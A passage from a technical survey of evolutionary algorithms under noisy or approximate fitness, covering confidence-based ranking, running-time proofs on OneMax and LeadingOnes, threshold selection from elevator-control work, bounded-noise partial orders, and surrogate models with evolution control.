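Halim and colleagues built this ranking into CMA-ES and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm picks at random between two possible parents when the test finds no clear difference between them, so a lead within the noise no longer affects the choice.

The test in the CMA-ES version is not very strict, with a confidence level of only 75 percent. A two-sided test at that level declares about a quarter of truly equal pairs different, which would be roughly 48 of the 190 pairs in a population of 20 if all were equal. Halim and colleagues acknowledge that testing so many pairs produces false differences, but they reply that the algorithm needs only a good enough set of survivors, not a perfect ranking.

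They tested the method on 100 problems, combining ten functions of ten variables with five kinds of noise at two strengths. Each algorithm had 31 runs per problem, with 100,000 evaluations per run. The table shows the number of problems on which confidence-based ranking did significantly better or worse than each rival. The CMA-ES results are for the versions that keep candidates within set bounds.

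| Rival | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRA-CMA-ES | 85 | 8 | 7 |
| RA-CMA-ES | 45 | 42 | 13 |
| OPL-CMA-ES | 48 | 15 | 37 |
| Genetic algorithm, 30 measurements each | 42 | 55 | 3 |
| Genetic algorithm, more for noisier candidates | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm, more in later generations | 68 | 32 | 0 |

Which method did better depended strongly on the kind of noise, which the totals don't show. When the noise was equally strong everywhere, the population-enlarging OPL-CMA-ES beat confidence-based ranking on 15 of 20 problems and lost on four. When the noise rose and fell in waves across the range of fitness values, confidence-based ranking won on 17 of 20 and lost on none. This agrees with Ahrari and colleagues' finding that population averaging depends on uniform noise.

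Uneven noise can also draw an algorithm towards the noisiest candidates, as in Goschin and colleagues' dice game. In a one-variable example, OPL-CMA-ES moved into a noisy region and missed the optimum, but the genetic algorithm with confidence-based ranking found it.

Adaptive measurement helped little when the noise was uniform. Across 20 such problems, confidence-based ranking beat the genetic algorithm with a fixed 30 measurements on only four and tied it on the other 16.

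### Proofs for strings of zeros and ones

Experiments don't show whether a method would still work on problems larger than those tested. Running-time proofs address this by bounding the average number of evaluations an algorithm needs to find the true optimum. They distinguish polynomial times, which grow like a fixed power of the problem size $n$, from exponential ones. For $n=100$, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$, so an algorithm that needs exponential time fails in practice.

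Most of the proofs concern OneMax and LeadingOnes, the two string problems from the previous section. OneMax counts all the ones in a string, while LeadingOnes counts only those before the first zero, so 1101 scores 3 in OneMax and 2 in LeadingOnes. The simplest algorithm, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, keeps one string. At each step it copies the string, flips each digit of the copy with probability $1/n$, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as high.

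Under one-bit noise, each evaluation misreads one random digit with probability $p$. This changes a OneMax score by one point, but it can reduce a perfect LeadingOnes score to zero if the misread digit is the first.

Unless stated otherwise, the proofs below assume that the algorithm scores the parent again at every comparison. Under this assumption, the (1+1) algorithm solves OneMax in polynomial time only if $p$ shrinks about as fast as $(\log n)/n$. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Roostapour, Pourhassan and Neumann, 2018) attributes this result to Droste.

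LeadingOnes tolerates much less. Sudholt (2018), in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, proved that for $p$ up to one half the running time is

$$\Theta(n^2)\cdot e^{\Theta(\min\{pn^2,\,n\})}$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". The upper bound has a simple explanation. Without noise, the algorithm needs about $n^2$ steps. The chance of getting through that many steps without a misreading is roughly $e^{-pn^2}$, so the algorithm needs about $e^{pn^2}$ attempts. This stays polynomial only if $p$ is at most of the order of $(\log n)/n^2$. For 100 digits, that is about one misreading in 2,000 evaluations, leaving aside constant factors.

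### When three measurements are enough, and when no number is

*Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier proof that OneMax can be solved in polynomial time with three measurements per string, even when $p=1$, meaning that every measurement misreads a digit. Near the optimum almost all digits are ones, so almost every reading is one point too low, which doesn't change how the strings rank. A reading that mistakes a zero for a one is more harmful because it comes out two points higher than usual. With two measurements, one such reading raises a worse offspring's average by a full point, so the offspring can tie with its parent and replace it, since the algorithm accepts ties. With three measurements, the average rises by only two thirds of a point, which is too little for a tie.

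This argument depends on the errors being nearly constant. If $p$ is one half, there is about a 1 in 64 chance that all three readings of the parent are a point too low and all three readings of a slightly worse offspring are correct. The offspring then ties with its parent and replaces it, which happens too often for a long string. For general noise rates, the proof that Qian and colleagues cite uses $4n^3$ measurements per string, or four million when $n=100$.

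Using a population takes far fewer evaluations here. Gießen and Kötzing proved that an algorithm that keeps $12\log(15n)/p$ parents, adds one offspring at a time and drops the lowest-scoring string solves OneMax under one-bit noise. A single parent with $24n\log n$ offspring per generation also suffices when $p$ is at least one half. Another proof covers an algorithm that accepts a new string only if it leads by at least one point.

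Taking more measurements can increase the running time. On LeadingOnes with $p=1$, the (1+1) algorithm takes exponential time with one measurement per string and polynomial time with about $\tfrac{4}{15}n^4\log n$ measurements per string. Qian and colleagues proved that the time becomes exponential again with $n^5$ or more.

This happens because the noise doesn't average to zero. Take a string of ten ones, the optimum. Every reading turns one of them into a zero, and the average score is 4.5. A string of nine ones and a final zero scores a perfect 10 whenever the last digit is misread, and its average is 4.6. With a moderate number of measurements, the averages are still random enough that the algorithm can choose the optimum. With very many, that randomness disappears and the averages behave like scores with a fixed error, so the difference of 0.1 favours the wrong string every time.

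Qian and colleagues also constructed noise that makes averaging useless. Their symmetric noise returns the true OneMax score $f$ half the time and $2n-f$ the other half. The average is $n$ for every string, so the (1+1) algorithm searches at random no matter how many times it measures each string. But a population of about $3\log n$ parents is enough to overcome this noise. False readings are never lower than true ones, so the best string can only rank last if every other string gets a false reading. The probability of this halves with each additional parent.

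In a similar example, half of all readings have the wrong sign. Resampling fails here too, but $8\log_2 n$ offspring per generation are enough, or about 53 for a string of 100 digits. Many of the offspring are exact copies of the parent or no worse than it, and they are very unlikely to all get false readings at once. In both examples, a fixed number of parents or offspring is not enough as $n$ grows.

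For LeadingOnes with ordinary one-bit noise, Sudholt proved a bound of $n^2e^{O(pn/\lambda)}$ with $\lambda$ offspring per generation, provided $\lambda$ is at least $3.42\log n$. At that minimum $\lambda$, the algorithm tolerates noise rates up to about $(\log n)^2/n$, far higher than the (1+1) algorithm can.

### Large errors and the median

Enlarging the population fails when the noise is strong and normally distributed. Roostapour and colleagues describe a proof by Friedrich and colleagues for an algorithm that repeatedly drops the lowest-scoring member of its population. If the standard deviation of the noise grows faster than $n$, no polynomial number of parents lets this algorithm solve OneMax in polynomial time, because the noise determines which string scores lowest, almost regardless of quality. The same algorithm can handle noise spread evenly over a fixed range, because a good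 string's score can't fall as low as a bad string's can.

Akimoto and colleagues proved that resampling can adapt any algorithm for a noise-free discrete problem to the same problem with normally distributed noise. If the original algorithm needs $r$ evaluations, the number of measurements per candidate grows with the noise variance times the logarithm of $r$. For example, if an algorithm succeeds within 1,000 evaluations with a probability of 90 percent and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives 316 measurements in place of each evaluation. This guarantees success with a probability of at least 81 percent. When they assume only that the noise has a finite variance, the required number of measurements per candidate grows in proportion to $r$.

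Even resampling fails if extreme errors are common enough. Morinaga and Akimoto analysed stable distributions, a family with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 in which lower values mean more extreme errors. Averaging $K$ measurements multiplies the scale of the error by $K^{1/\alpha-1}$. For the normal distribution ($\alpha=2$), averaging 100 measurements reduces the error to a tenth. For the Cauchy distribution ($\alpha=1$), averaging has no effect. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$, averaging 100 measurements makes the error 100 times larger, because the average depends almost entirely on the worst outlier.

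Their alternative, sign averaging, pairs the measurements of two candidates and selects the candidate that scored higher in more pairs, regardless of the size of each difference. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about the noise, the probability of ordering the two medians correctly approaches 1 as the number of measurements grows.

The median can also resist bias. Under one-bit noise with $p$ below one half, most readings of a string are correct, so the median of many readings is its true score, even on LeadingOnes. At $p=1$, nearly every reading is wrong, so the median doesn't help. Using the median also changes the goal when errors are lopsided, because a candidate that usually scores zero but sometimes scores very high can have a good average and a median of zero.

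Qian and colleagues constructed another kind of noise that defeats both populations and resampling with any fixed number of measurements. In one range of OneMax scores, the averages favour better strings only slightly, so the algorithm needs many measurements. In another range, rare, very large errors make the averages favour worse strings, so the algorithm does better with a single measurement. They proved that an adaptive rule, which they chose to fit this noise, solves the problem in polynomial time. The rule accepts a single measurement of each string if the two scores differ by at least $3n$ but less than $n^4$, and otherwise takes $n^5$ measurements of each.

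### Keeping the parent's first score

Antipov and Doerr dropped the assumption that the algorithm scores the parent again at every comparison. Without this rescoring, the (1+1) algorithm can tolerate a constant noise rate on LeadingOnes, up from about $(\log n)/n^2$.

Their proof follows the parent's stored score, which can be right, too high or too low. Let $q$ be the probability that an evaluation misreads a digit, and suppose that each mutation changes exactly one digit. A wrong score is slow to repair, since the chance of repairing it is only about $(1-q)/n$ per step. But wrong scores arise just as rarely. For the stored score to become too high, the noise has to hit one particular digit. For it to become too low, the mutation has to produce a real improvement that the noise then hides. Together these have a probability of at most $2q/n$ per step. The average time from one correct stored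 score to the next is therefore at most

$$1+\frac{2q}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{1-q}=\frac{1+q}{1-q}$$

steps, which is three when half of all evaluations are wrong.

With re-scoring, a misreading makes a parent near the optimum look bad in a fraction of about $q$ of comparisons, while each step has only about a $1/n$ chance of a real improvement. The algorithm therefore loses good strings much faster than it finds better ones, unless $q$ is tiny.

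Antipov and Doerr also proved a similar result for noise and mutations that can each change several digits. The proof requires mutation to change more digits than the noise does, so the algorithm is more likely to repair a wrong score than to make it worse. When each mutation changes about 1.4 digits, the proof covers up to about 0.39 misread digits per evaluation on average.

In experiments, the algorithm tolerated more noise than that. Antipov and Doerr ran it 128 times for each setting on strings of 8 to 512 digits, with a limit of $100n^2$ steps. With an average of one misread digit per evaluation, about 63 percent of evaluations contained an error, but the version that kept the parent's first score found the optimum within the limit in all but one run. In that run, the noise had hidden three zeros in the parent, and the algorithm needed about 1.4 times the step limit. The version that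 re-scored the parent used twice as many evaluations per step and reached less than a tenth of the maximum score on strings of 512 digits.

Keeping the first score is not always safe. Antipov and Doerr cite two analyses of an ant-inspired algorithm that searches for the shortest route when delays vary at random. The algorithm succeeds if it re-scores routes but essentially fails otherwise. Sudholt explains that the delays can make the ants risk-seeking and lead them onto a worse route. On LeadingOnes the search can soon catch up with an inflated score, but in the routing problem there may be no route reliably as fast as one lucky trip.

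### Errors that candidates share

All these results assume that the noise affects each new candidate independently. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging over $\mu$ candidates leaves an error with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{\mu}}$$

With $\rho=0$, this is the usual $\sigma/\sqrt{\mu}$. With $\rho=0.25$, a hundred candidates leave 51 percent of the original error, and no population size can reduce it below half. The remaining error harmfully changes the candidates' order when only some of them share it, as with a reward model's bias toward long answers.

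## Requiring a minimum difference: threshold selection since 2001

Resampling and population averaging try to reduce the effect of errors by using more scores. Threshold selection instead makes the comparison stricter. An offspring replaces its parent only if its measured fitness is better by at least a set margin, $\tau$. Otherwise the parent stays, so most spurious fine distinctions no longer determine which candidate survives.

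In *Thresholding*, Markon, Arnold and colleagues (2001) proposed that evolution strategies accept an offspring only if its score beats its parent's by a minimum difference. They built on Arnold and Beyer's analysis of overvalued parents, whose inflated scores keep out inferior offspring with lucky scores. The amount of inflation depends on the parent's luck, so Markon and colleagues proposed an explicit threshold that the designer can choose.

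### The elevator problem

The rule came from work for Fujitec, an elevator manufacturer. In a building with several elevators, a group controller decides which car answers which call. Fujitec used a neural network for this and wanted to use simulations to find better weights for it. Passengers arrive at random, so the same network gets a different average waiting time in each simulation.

Markon and colleagues tested their rule on the sphere function and on a simplified elevator model, the S-ring. Bartz-Beielstein, Preuss and Markon describe the model in *Validation and Optimization of an Elevator Simulation Model with Modern Search Heuristics*. It treats the way up and the way down as one loop and visits the floors in turn. At each visit, a passenger arrives with probability $p$. If a passenger is waiting where a car has stopped, the controller either takes the passenger or sends the car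 on. The score is the average number of floors with someone waiting, so lower is better. Always taking the passenger is the best policy only in heavy traffic, when $p$ is above one half. In lighter traffic, it can be better to leave a passenger for the car behind, which keeps the cars from bunching.

Longer simulations of this model are less noisy. In *A Parallel Approach to Elevator Optimization Based on Soft Computing*, Bartz-Beielstein, Markon and Preuss report a standard deviation of about 2.5 percent for 1,000 steps and 0.3 percent for 100,000 steps. For a building with ten floors, three cars and $p=0.2$, their evolution strategy reduced the average number of waiting passengers from 9.2 to 5.8. An improvement that large is easy to detect with 2.5 percent noise, but a final improvement of half a percent is not.

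In *Optimal Elevator Group Control by Evolution Strategies*, Beielstein, Ewald and Markon later tried threshold selection on Fujitec's full simulator, with 36 adjustable network weights. They made 80 runs of 5,000 evaluations each, which took more than a week of computing. Half the runs used threshold selection, and the other half kept a parent until an offspring beat it by any amount. They then tested the best controller from each run with new random passengers, so a lucky score during the search could not inflate the final result. The controllers found with threshold selection could handle about 2,069 passengers an hour on average, compared with 1,925 for the others. The advantage of about 7 percent held for both population sizes and both ratios of offspring to parents tested.

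Their recipe for threshold selection also includes measuring parents and offspring repeatedly to estimate the noise, so some of the gain may come from the extra measurements rather than the threshold.

### The threshold as a hypothesis test

Beielstein and Markon (2002), in *Threshold Selection, Hypothesis Tests, and DOE Methods*, treated the rule as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the offspring is no better than its parent, and the algorithm accepts the offspring only if the measurements give enough evidence against this. The algorithm can accept an offspring that is no better (a false acceptance, or alpha error) or reject one that is better (a missed improvement, or beta error). For a given number of measurements, raising $\tau$ makes false acceptances rarer and missed improvements more common.

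Suppose a controller has a true average waiting time of 30 seconds, and each simulation adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 second. The algorithm simulates the parent and the offspring once each, so the error in the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ seconds. For the algorithm to accept equally good offspring only 5 percent of the time, $\tau$ must be $1.645\times1.41$, or 2.33 seconds. For 1 percent, it must be 3.29 seconds. The table shows how often the algorithm accepts different offspring.

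| Offspring's true waiting time | No threshold | $\tau=2.33$ | $\tau=3.29$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds | 98% | 68% | 42% |
| 29 seconds | 76% | 17% | 5% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 31 seconds | 24% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Whether the threshold helps depends on how common good offspring are. If half of all offspring are a second better than the parent and half are a second worse, the search gains 0.26 seconds per offspring without a threshold and only 0.08 seconds with $\tau=2.33$. But if nine out of ten offspring are a second worse, which is more typical late in a search, the search loses 0.14 seconds per offspring without a threshold and gains about 0.01 seconds with $\tau=2.33$.

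In this simple case there is a formula for the best threshold. If there are $k$ offspring that are worse by $\Delta$ for each one that is better by $\Delta$, and each measurement has an error of $\sigma$, the threshold that gives the fastest progress is

$$\tau=\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta}\ln k$$

This is zero when good and bad offspring are equally common, and 2.2 seconds when bad ones are nine times as common. Beielstein and Markon also derived optimal thresholds and applied them to a simple model of random search and a simplified elevator simulator.

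The share of mistakes among accepted offspring can be much higher than the test's 5 percent error rate. In the example, when nine out of ten offspring are worse than their parents, about a third of those that pass the 2.33-second threshold are worse too.

In practice the noise level is unknown. The recipe of Beielstein and colleagues is to measure both candidates $n$ times, estimate the standard deviation $s$ from the results, and set

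$$\tau=t\cdot s\sqrt{2/n}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on $n$ and on the chosen rate of false acceptances. With ten simulations of each controller, $s=1$ and a rate of 5 percent, the threshold falls to 0.78 seconds. The algorithm then accepts an offspring that is a second better about 70 percent of the time, up from 17 percent, but uses 20 simulations for each comparison in place of two. To save time, it can repeat the measurements only every few generations. Beielstein and colleagues also lower the permitted rate of false acceptances during the run, so the search explores freely at first and becomes stricter later.

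Threshold selection is easy to confuse with threshold accepting, which Gunter Dueck and Tobias Scheuer introduced in 1990. Threshold selection requires a new candidate to be better than the old one by a minimum amount, whereas threshold accepting lets it replace the old one even if it is slightly worse, as long as the loss stays below a limit. With a limit of 2 seconds, a controller with a waiting time of 31 seconds could replace one with 30 seconds even if both measurements were exact. This is meant to help the search escape local optima, and the limit shrinks towards zero as the search goes on.

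### Candidates that cannot be compared

A hypothesis test still makes some false acceptances. Rudolph, in *A Partial Order Approach to Noisy Fitness Functions*, avoids them completely by assuming that the error never exceeds a known bound $a$. A candidate with a measured score of $m$ then has a true score between $m-a$ and $m+a$. If two measured scores differ by more than the threshold of $2a$, these intervals don't overlap and one candidate is certainly better. Otherwise the candidates are incomparable.

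The result is a partial order, in which some pairs are ranked and others aren't. This differs from sorting candidates into groups of equals. If $a=1$ and lower scores are better, a score of 10 is incomparable with 11.5, and 11.5 is incomparable with 13, but 10 beats 13.

Rudolph's algorithm removes a parent only when an offspring certainly beats it. Offspring incomparable with every parent can only fill empty places.

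He proved that the true optimum is always in the set of candidates that no other beats. Let $f^*$ be the optimum's true score. Its measured score is at most $f^*+a$, and no candidate can have a measured score below $f^*-a$, so the optimum's measured score is at most $2a$ above the lowest one. Beating a candidate requires a lead of more than $2a$, so no candidate can beat the optimum.

A second theorem limits how bad the other unbeaten candidates can be. The lowest measured score is at most $f^*+a$, and every unbeaten candidate's measured score is within $2a$ of it, so none exceeds $f^*+3a$. Rudolph therefore calls these candidates $3a$-optimal. But the bound applies to their measured scores, and their true scores can be another $a$ higher. Suppose $a=1$, the optimum has a true score of 0 and a measured score of 1, and another candidate has a true score of 4 and a measured score of 3. Their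 intervals, 0 to 2 and 2 to 4, touch, so neither candidate beats the other, although their true scores differ by $4a$.

According to a third theorem, the whole population will eventually consist of unbeaten candidates and stay that way if the search space is finite and the mutation operator can produce any set of offspring from any parents.

These proofs assume that the algorithm scores each candidate only once, so it makes no difference whether the error is fresh or fixed. The errors also don't have to average zero. This is an advantage over resampling. But $a$ is difficult to find. Rudolph argues that measuring instruments have technical limits, so bounded noise is at least as realistic as a normal distribution, which has no bound. A reward model has no comparable specification. If it sometimes scores a correct answer well below a wrong one, a safe value of $a$ would have to be large enough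 to make many clearly different answers incomparable.

When the noise is new each time, further measurements can make candidates comparable again. Each measurement gives an interval that must contain the true score, so Rudolph uses the overlap of the intervals rather than an average of the measurements. If $a=10$ and a candidate scores 42 and then 55, the intervals are 32 to 52 and 45 to 65, so the true score is between 45 and 52.

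If the noise is spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$, the average width after $n$ measurements is $2/(n+1)$ of the original width. Nine measurements reduce it to a fifth and 99 to a fiftieth. This is faster than averaging, where the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the method depends on errors close to the bounds, and these are rare when the noise is more bell-shaped. For a family of bounded distributions with a shape parameter $b$, where $b=1$ is evenly spread noise, the width shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/b}$. With $b=4$, halving the width takes about 16 times as many measurements.

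Rudolph tested the algorithm on a bowl-shaped function of 30 whole numbers, with 50 parents and 50 offspring. In single runs, once the population was close to the optimum, nearly all parents began to survive from one generation to the next because their scores had become incomparable. He used this as the signal to start repeating measurements. Over 50 runs with $a=10$, the best true score in the final population averaged 0.13 and the worst averaged 0.25, where the optimum is 0. This is far more precise than a single measurement allows, but it took 2.2 million repeat measurements per run, or about 14 for every new candidate. None of the final populations contained the optimum. Rudolph acknowledges that his rules require many repeat measurements, and that his third theorem doesn't cover these rules because the partial order changes as the intervals shrink.

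### What thresholds do on OneMax

In *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013) proved how much one-bit noise the (1+1) algorithm can tolerate on OneMax with different thresholds. As before, $p$ is the probability that a measurement misreads a digit, and the algorithm re-scores the parent at every comparison. OneMax scores are whole numbers, so a threshold of 1 only stops the algorithm from accepting ties.

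Even that makes a large difference. For a string of 100 digits with a single zero left and $p = 0.18$, the table gives the chance that the algorithm accepts an offspring that is truly one point better or one point worse.

| Threshold | One point better | One point worse |
|---|---|---|
| None (ties accepted) | over 99.9% | 15% |
| 1 | 85% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 15% | 0 |

Without a threshold, a single error can cause a worse offspring to be accepted. If the parent's reading is a point too low and the offspring's is correct, they tie, and the offspring is accepted. With a threshold of 1, the parent's reading must be too low and the offspring's too high. An offspring's reading is rarely too high near the optimum, because the noise has to flip one of its two zeros.

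A mutation that changes one digit is 99 times as likely to spoil a one as to repair the last zero. Without a threshold, the algorithm would therefore accept about 15 deteriorations for every improvement, whereas with a threshold of 1 it accepts about 13 improvements for every deterioration.

With a threshold of 2, a worse offspring can never replace its parent. The two readings can be wrong by at most two points in total, so an offspring that is one point worse can appear at most one point better.

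Qian, Yu and Zhou also proposed a smooth threshold. It accepts every offspring that leads by at least two points, rejects every one that doesn't lead, and accepts a one-point lead with probability $1/(5n)$, which is one time in 500 for 100 digits. The next table shows the noise rates for which each rule has a polynomial running time and the upper bound on that time, leaving out constant factors.

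| Rule | Noise rates tolerated | Bound on running time |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring, no threshold | up to the order of $(\log n)/n$ | polynomial |
| Re-scoring, threshold 1 | at least up to $1/(2e)$, about 0.18 | $n^3$ |
| Re-scoring, threshold 2 | almost up to 1 | $n\log n/(p(1-p))$ |
| Re-scoring, smooth threshold | all | $n^8$ |
| Keeping the parent's first score, no threshold | almost up to 1 | $n^2+n/(1-p)$ |

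The last row weakens the case for thresholds on this problem. Qian, Yu and Zhou point out that an algorithm that keeps the parent's first score already tolerates nearly all noise. The thresholds mostly undo the harm caused by re-scoring. The smooth threshold does better only when almost every measurement is wrong, and its running-time bound of $n^8$ is $10^{16}$ for a string of 100 digits. The true running time may be much shorter, since the proof relies on several pessimistic assumptions.

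For this algorithm, OneMax is also the easiest function with a single optimum, and any noise makes it harder. Qian, Yu and Zhou proved that some kinds of noise make the search faster on Trap, a function whose scores lead away from the optimum. They suggest that noise needs to be handled only on problems of moderate difficulty or less. On a function like Trap, a threshold could filter out the errors that speed up the search.

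### Real improvements below the threshold

A threshold of 2 on OneMax tolerates nearly all noise but fails without noise. A string with a single zero can improve by only one point, so an algorithm that reads the scores correctly always rejects the optimum. It can finish only if noise makes the parent look a point worse while the offspring is scored correctly. For 100 digits, this last step takes about 1,100 attempts on average when $p$ is one half, 28,000 when $p$ is 0.01 and 2.7 million when $p$ is 0.0001. The smooth threshold avoids this problem by occasionally accepting a one-point improvement.

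The same thing happens on the sphere function, where no offspring can improve on its parent by more than $R^2$, the parent's own loss. With $\tau=2.33$, once the parent is within about 1.5 of the optimum, even an offspring at the optimum falls short of the threshold. The search can then continue only when measurement errors make an offspring's improvement appear to exceed the threshold.

Lowering $\tau$ near the optimum lets the algorithm accept small improvements, but it also accepts more false ones unless it takes more measurements. Halving $\tau$ at the same rate of false acceptances takes about four times as many measurements. But the schedule that Beielstein and colleagues used becomes stricter as the remaining improvements get smaller. The permitted rate of false acceptances falls to zero by the end of the run, and with normally distributed noise no finite lead is then large enough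 to be accepted.

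## When the fitness function is itself learned: surrogates, 2000 to 2006

An evolutionary algorithm may need thousands of evaluations, and in engineering each one can be a slow simulation. Jin's *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* reports that one three-dimensional airflow simulation can take more than ten hours on a high-performance computer. At ten hours each, 100 generations of 12 candidates would take about 16 months to simulate one after another. Engineers therefore fitted faster models to the results of earlier simulations and let the algorithm select candidates by the models' predictions. A model that stands in for the real evaluation is called a surrogate.

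Jin's survey also covers art, music and some industrial design, where no formula for quality exists and a person has to judge it. A person rating one candidate after another soon gets tired, so a model of their opinions is useful there too. Language model training uses reward models for the same purpose.

Engineers were already used to approximations. Jin treats a physical experiment as the true fitness, which for a turbine blade means a wind-tunnel test. Designers usually replace the test with a simulation of the full equations of fluid flow, and sometimes use simpler equations that ignore viscosity or a two-dimensional calculation instead. A surrogate is a formula or a neural network that predicts performance from the blade's shape without modeling the physics. In the rest of this section, the "true function" is whatever the surrogate replaces, usually a simulation.

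### False optima

A false optimum is an optimum of the surrogate but not of the true function. Jin warns that an algorithm relying only on a surrogate will very likely converge to a false optimum, because a limited number of simulations can't produce a model that is accurate everywhere.

*A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions* (Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff, 2002) studied how a surrogate's errors affect convergence. *Approximate Fitness Functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2006), a patent held by Honda's European research institute, describes experiments on the same question. Jin and Sendhoff used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the lowest point of the two-dimensional Ackley function, a surface with many small dips and one deep hole in the middle. They then trained a small neural network on 600 of the points the algorithm had evaluated. When they ran the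 algorithm on the network, the algorithm converged to a false minimum.

Jin and Sendhoff deliberately took their data from an earlier search, because engineers often have no other data. Such data are dense where the earlier search went and sparse elsewhere. The same problem occurred with the Rosenbrock function, which has a long curved valley. When the network was trained on 150 points from one run, its surface was almost flat on one side, and its lowest point was where the true loss is very large.

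Adding 150 random points to the training data removed the false minima from both two-dimensional problems. In twelve dimensions, Jin and Sendhoff added 450 random points to 1,000 points from earlier searches, and the algorithm still converged to the wrong place on both functions. The networks had fitted their training data well, so the problem could not be detected from the quality of the fit.

Random points stop working as the number of dimensions grows because covering the space takes far more of them. In two dimensions, 150 points are enough for a 12 by 12 grid. In twelve dimensions, a grid with only two values for each variable has 4,096 points.

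### Errors that offspring inherit

A surrogate's error is fixed, so averaging repeated scores leaves it unchanged. As Jin and Branke conclude, only the true function can correct it.

A surrogate's error matters only if it changes how the candidates rank. *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin and Rasheed, 2005) describes a way to judge a surrogate by its effect on selection. By this measure, a surrogate is perfect if the algorithm selects the same candidates as it would with the true function, however wrong the predicted values are.

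Within a single generation, fixed errors and fresh noise have the same effect. If the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$ and are independent of true fitness, and both follow bell curves, the Miller-Goldberg formula gives the share of the measured gain that is error:

$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

As an illustration, take a surrogate whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2.

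| Spread of true fitness, $\sigma_F$ | Share of the measured gain that is error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 94% |

The surrogate is equally accurate in every row, but it guides a search well at the start, when the candidates differ a lot, and poorly near the end.

A parent that scores well because of noise does not pass that advantage to its offspring, because the noise in their scores is new. But if a surrogate overestimates the fitness of blades with thick edges, a thick-edged parent has thick-edged offspring, and their scores are too high as well. Selection then favours the thickest of these, and the overestimate grows.

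To put numbers on this, suppose the optimizer picks the best of eight candidates in each generation, with $\sigma_F=0.05$ and $\sigma_E=0.2$. The winner's measured lead is 0.293 points on average, of which 0.017 is real and 0.276 is error. Assume that offspring inherit their parent's true fitness on average and that mutation restores the same spread each time. After ten generations, the latest winner compares with the starting population as follows:

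| | Fresh noise | Fixed error, fully inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true fitness | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gain in measured score | 0.45 | 2.9 |
| Gain when scored again | 0.17 | 2.9 |

Fresh noise never adds more than one generation's worth of false gain, which a second measurement removes, but false gain from inherited error builds up in one direction and reappears when the measurement is repeated.

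The true gain is the same in both columns only because the overrated feature does not lower true fitness. Suppose instead each point of undeserved score lowers true fitness by a tenth of a point, as padding in an answer might. With the other numbers unchanged, the measured score rises by 2.7 points over ten generations while true fitness falls by 0.08.

Offspring usually inherit a surrogate's fixed errors. Most surrogates are smooth functions that give similar designs similar scores, and therefore similar errors, and small mutations keep offspring close to their parents. Surrogates rarely make a fixed error confined to one exact design, which would recur if that design were scored again but would not pass to its offspring.

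Fresh noise can also become heritable if the algorithm passes scores from parents to offspring. One shortcut, fitness inheritance, gives an offspring the average of its parents' scores instead of evaluating it. If one parent's score was 2 points too high by chance and the other's was exact, the error adds 1 point to the offspring's score.

### Going back to the true function

Evolution control means using the true function for part of a search that otherwise relies on a surrogate. In individual-based control, the algorithm re-scores some candidates in each generation with the true function. In generation-based control, it uses the true function for every candidate in some generations and the surrogate in the others. Generation-based control suits parallel computers, which can run a whole generation's simulations at once.

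Jin and Sendhoff tested individual-based control on the twelve-dimensional Ackley function, with 3 parents and 12 offspring per generation, and averaged the results over ten runs. When they re-scored randomly chosen candidates, the search converged properly only if they re-scored at least nine of the 12. Re-scoring the candidates that the surrogate rated highest worked much better. When they re-scored five of these, the reported fitness of the best design was close to its true fitness, and when they re-scored more than seven, the algorithm found a near-optimum.

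Re-scoring the highest-rated candidates is sensible because overrated designs collect at the top of the ranking, as in the optimizer's curse. It catches the errors that would otherwise determine which designs become parents, but it misses good designs that the surrogate underrates, since these never reach the top.

The new true scores are also training data. When Jin and Sendhoff retrained the network on them during the search, re-scoring two candidates per generation was enough to make the reported fitness correct, but finding a good solution took re-scoring about half. On the Rosenbrock function, re-scoring six candidates was enough without retraining, and five were enough with it.

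Occasional checks against the true function may not be enough. An earlier method described in the patent evaluated only the fittest candidate, once every 50 generations, and then retrained its network. The network still misdirected the search when the true function was complex.

Jin and Branke sum up the experiments of the time with the rule of thumb that a search converges correctly if more than half of all evaluations use the true function. At that rate, a surrogate can save at most half the simulations in a search of a given length. They also describe a scheme that needs fewer true evaluations. It sorts the population into clusters of similar designs and uses the true function to re-score the design nearest the centre of each cluster. This worked in most cases with only 30 percent of the candidates re-scored. These figures come from a few test functions, and Jin and Branke note that a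 rigorous analysis of convergence was still lacking.

Another option is to re-score the candidates whose predicted scores are most uncertain. Some surrogates, such as Kriging models, give an error estimate for each point, which is typically large far from the training data. Re-scoring candidates there improves the model where data is sparse. Jin and Branke cite a comparison in which selecting candidates for both high predicted quality and high uncertainty worked better than using either criterion alone. Jin and Rasheed also describe using several neural networks and accepting a prediction only if the networks disagreed little, because their errors tended to be larger where they disagreed.

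### Fixed and adaptive schedules

The simplest schedule uses the true function at fixed intervals. But a surrogate's accuracy changes as the search moves into new areas, and Jin reports that a fixed schedule can make the search oscillate strongly when the surrogate's errors are large.

Jin and Sendhoff's adaptive schedule divides the search into cycles of equal length. At the end of each cycle, the algorithm compares the surrogate's predictions with the true scores it has just collected. If the error is $E$ and the largest acceptable error is $E_{\max}$, the number of generations that use the true function in the next cycle is

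$$\eta_{\text{next}}=\eta_{\min}+\left\lfloor\frac{E}{E_{\max}}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\right\rfloor$$

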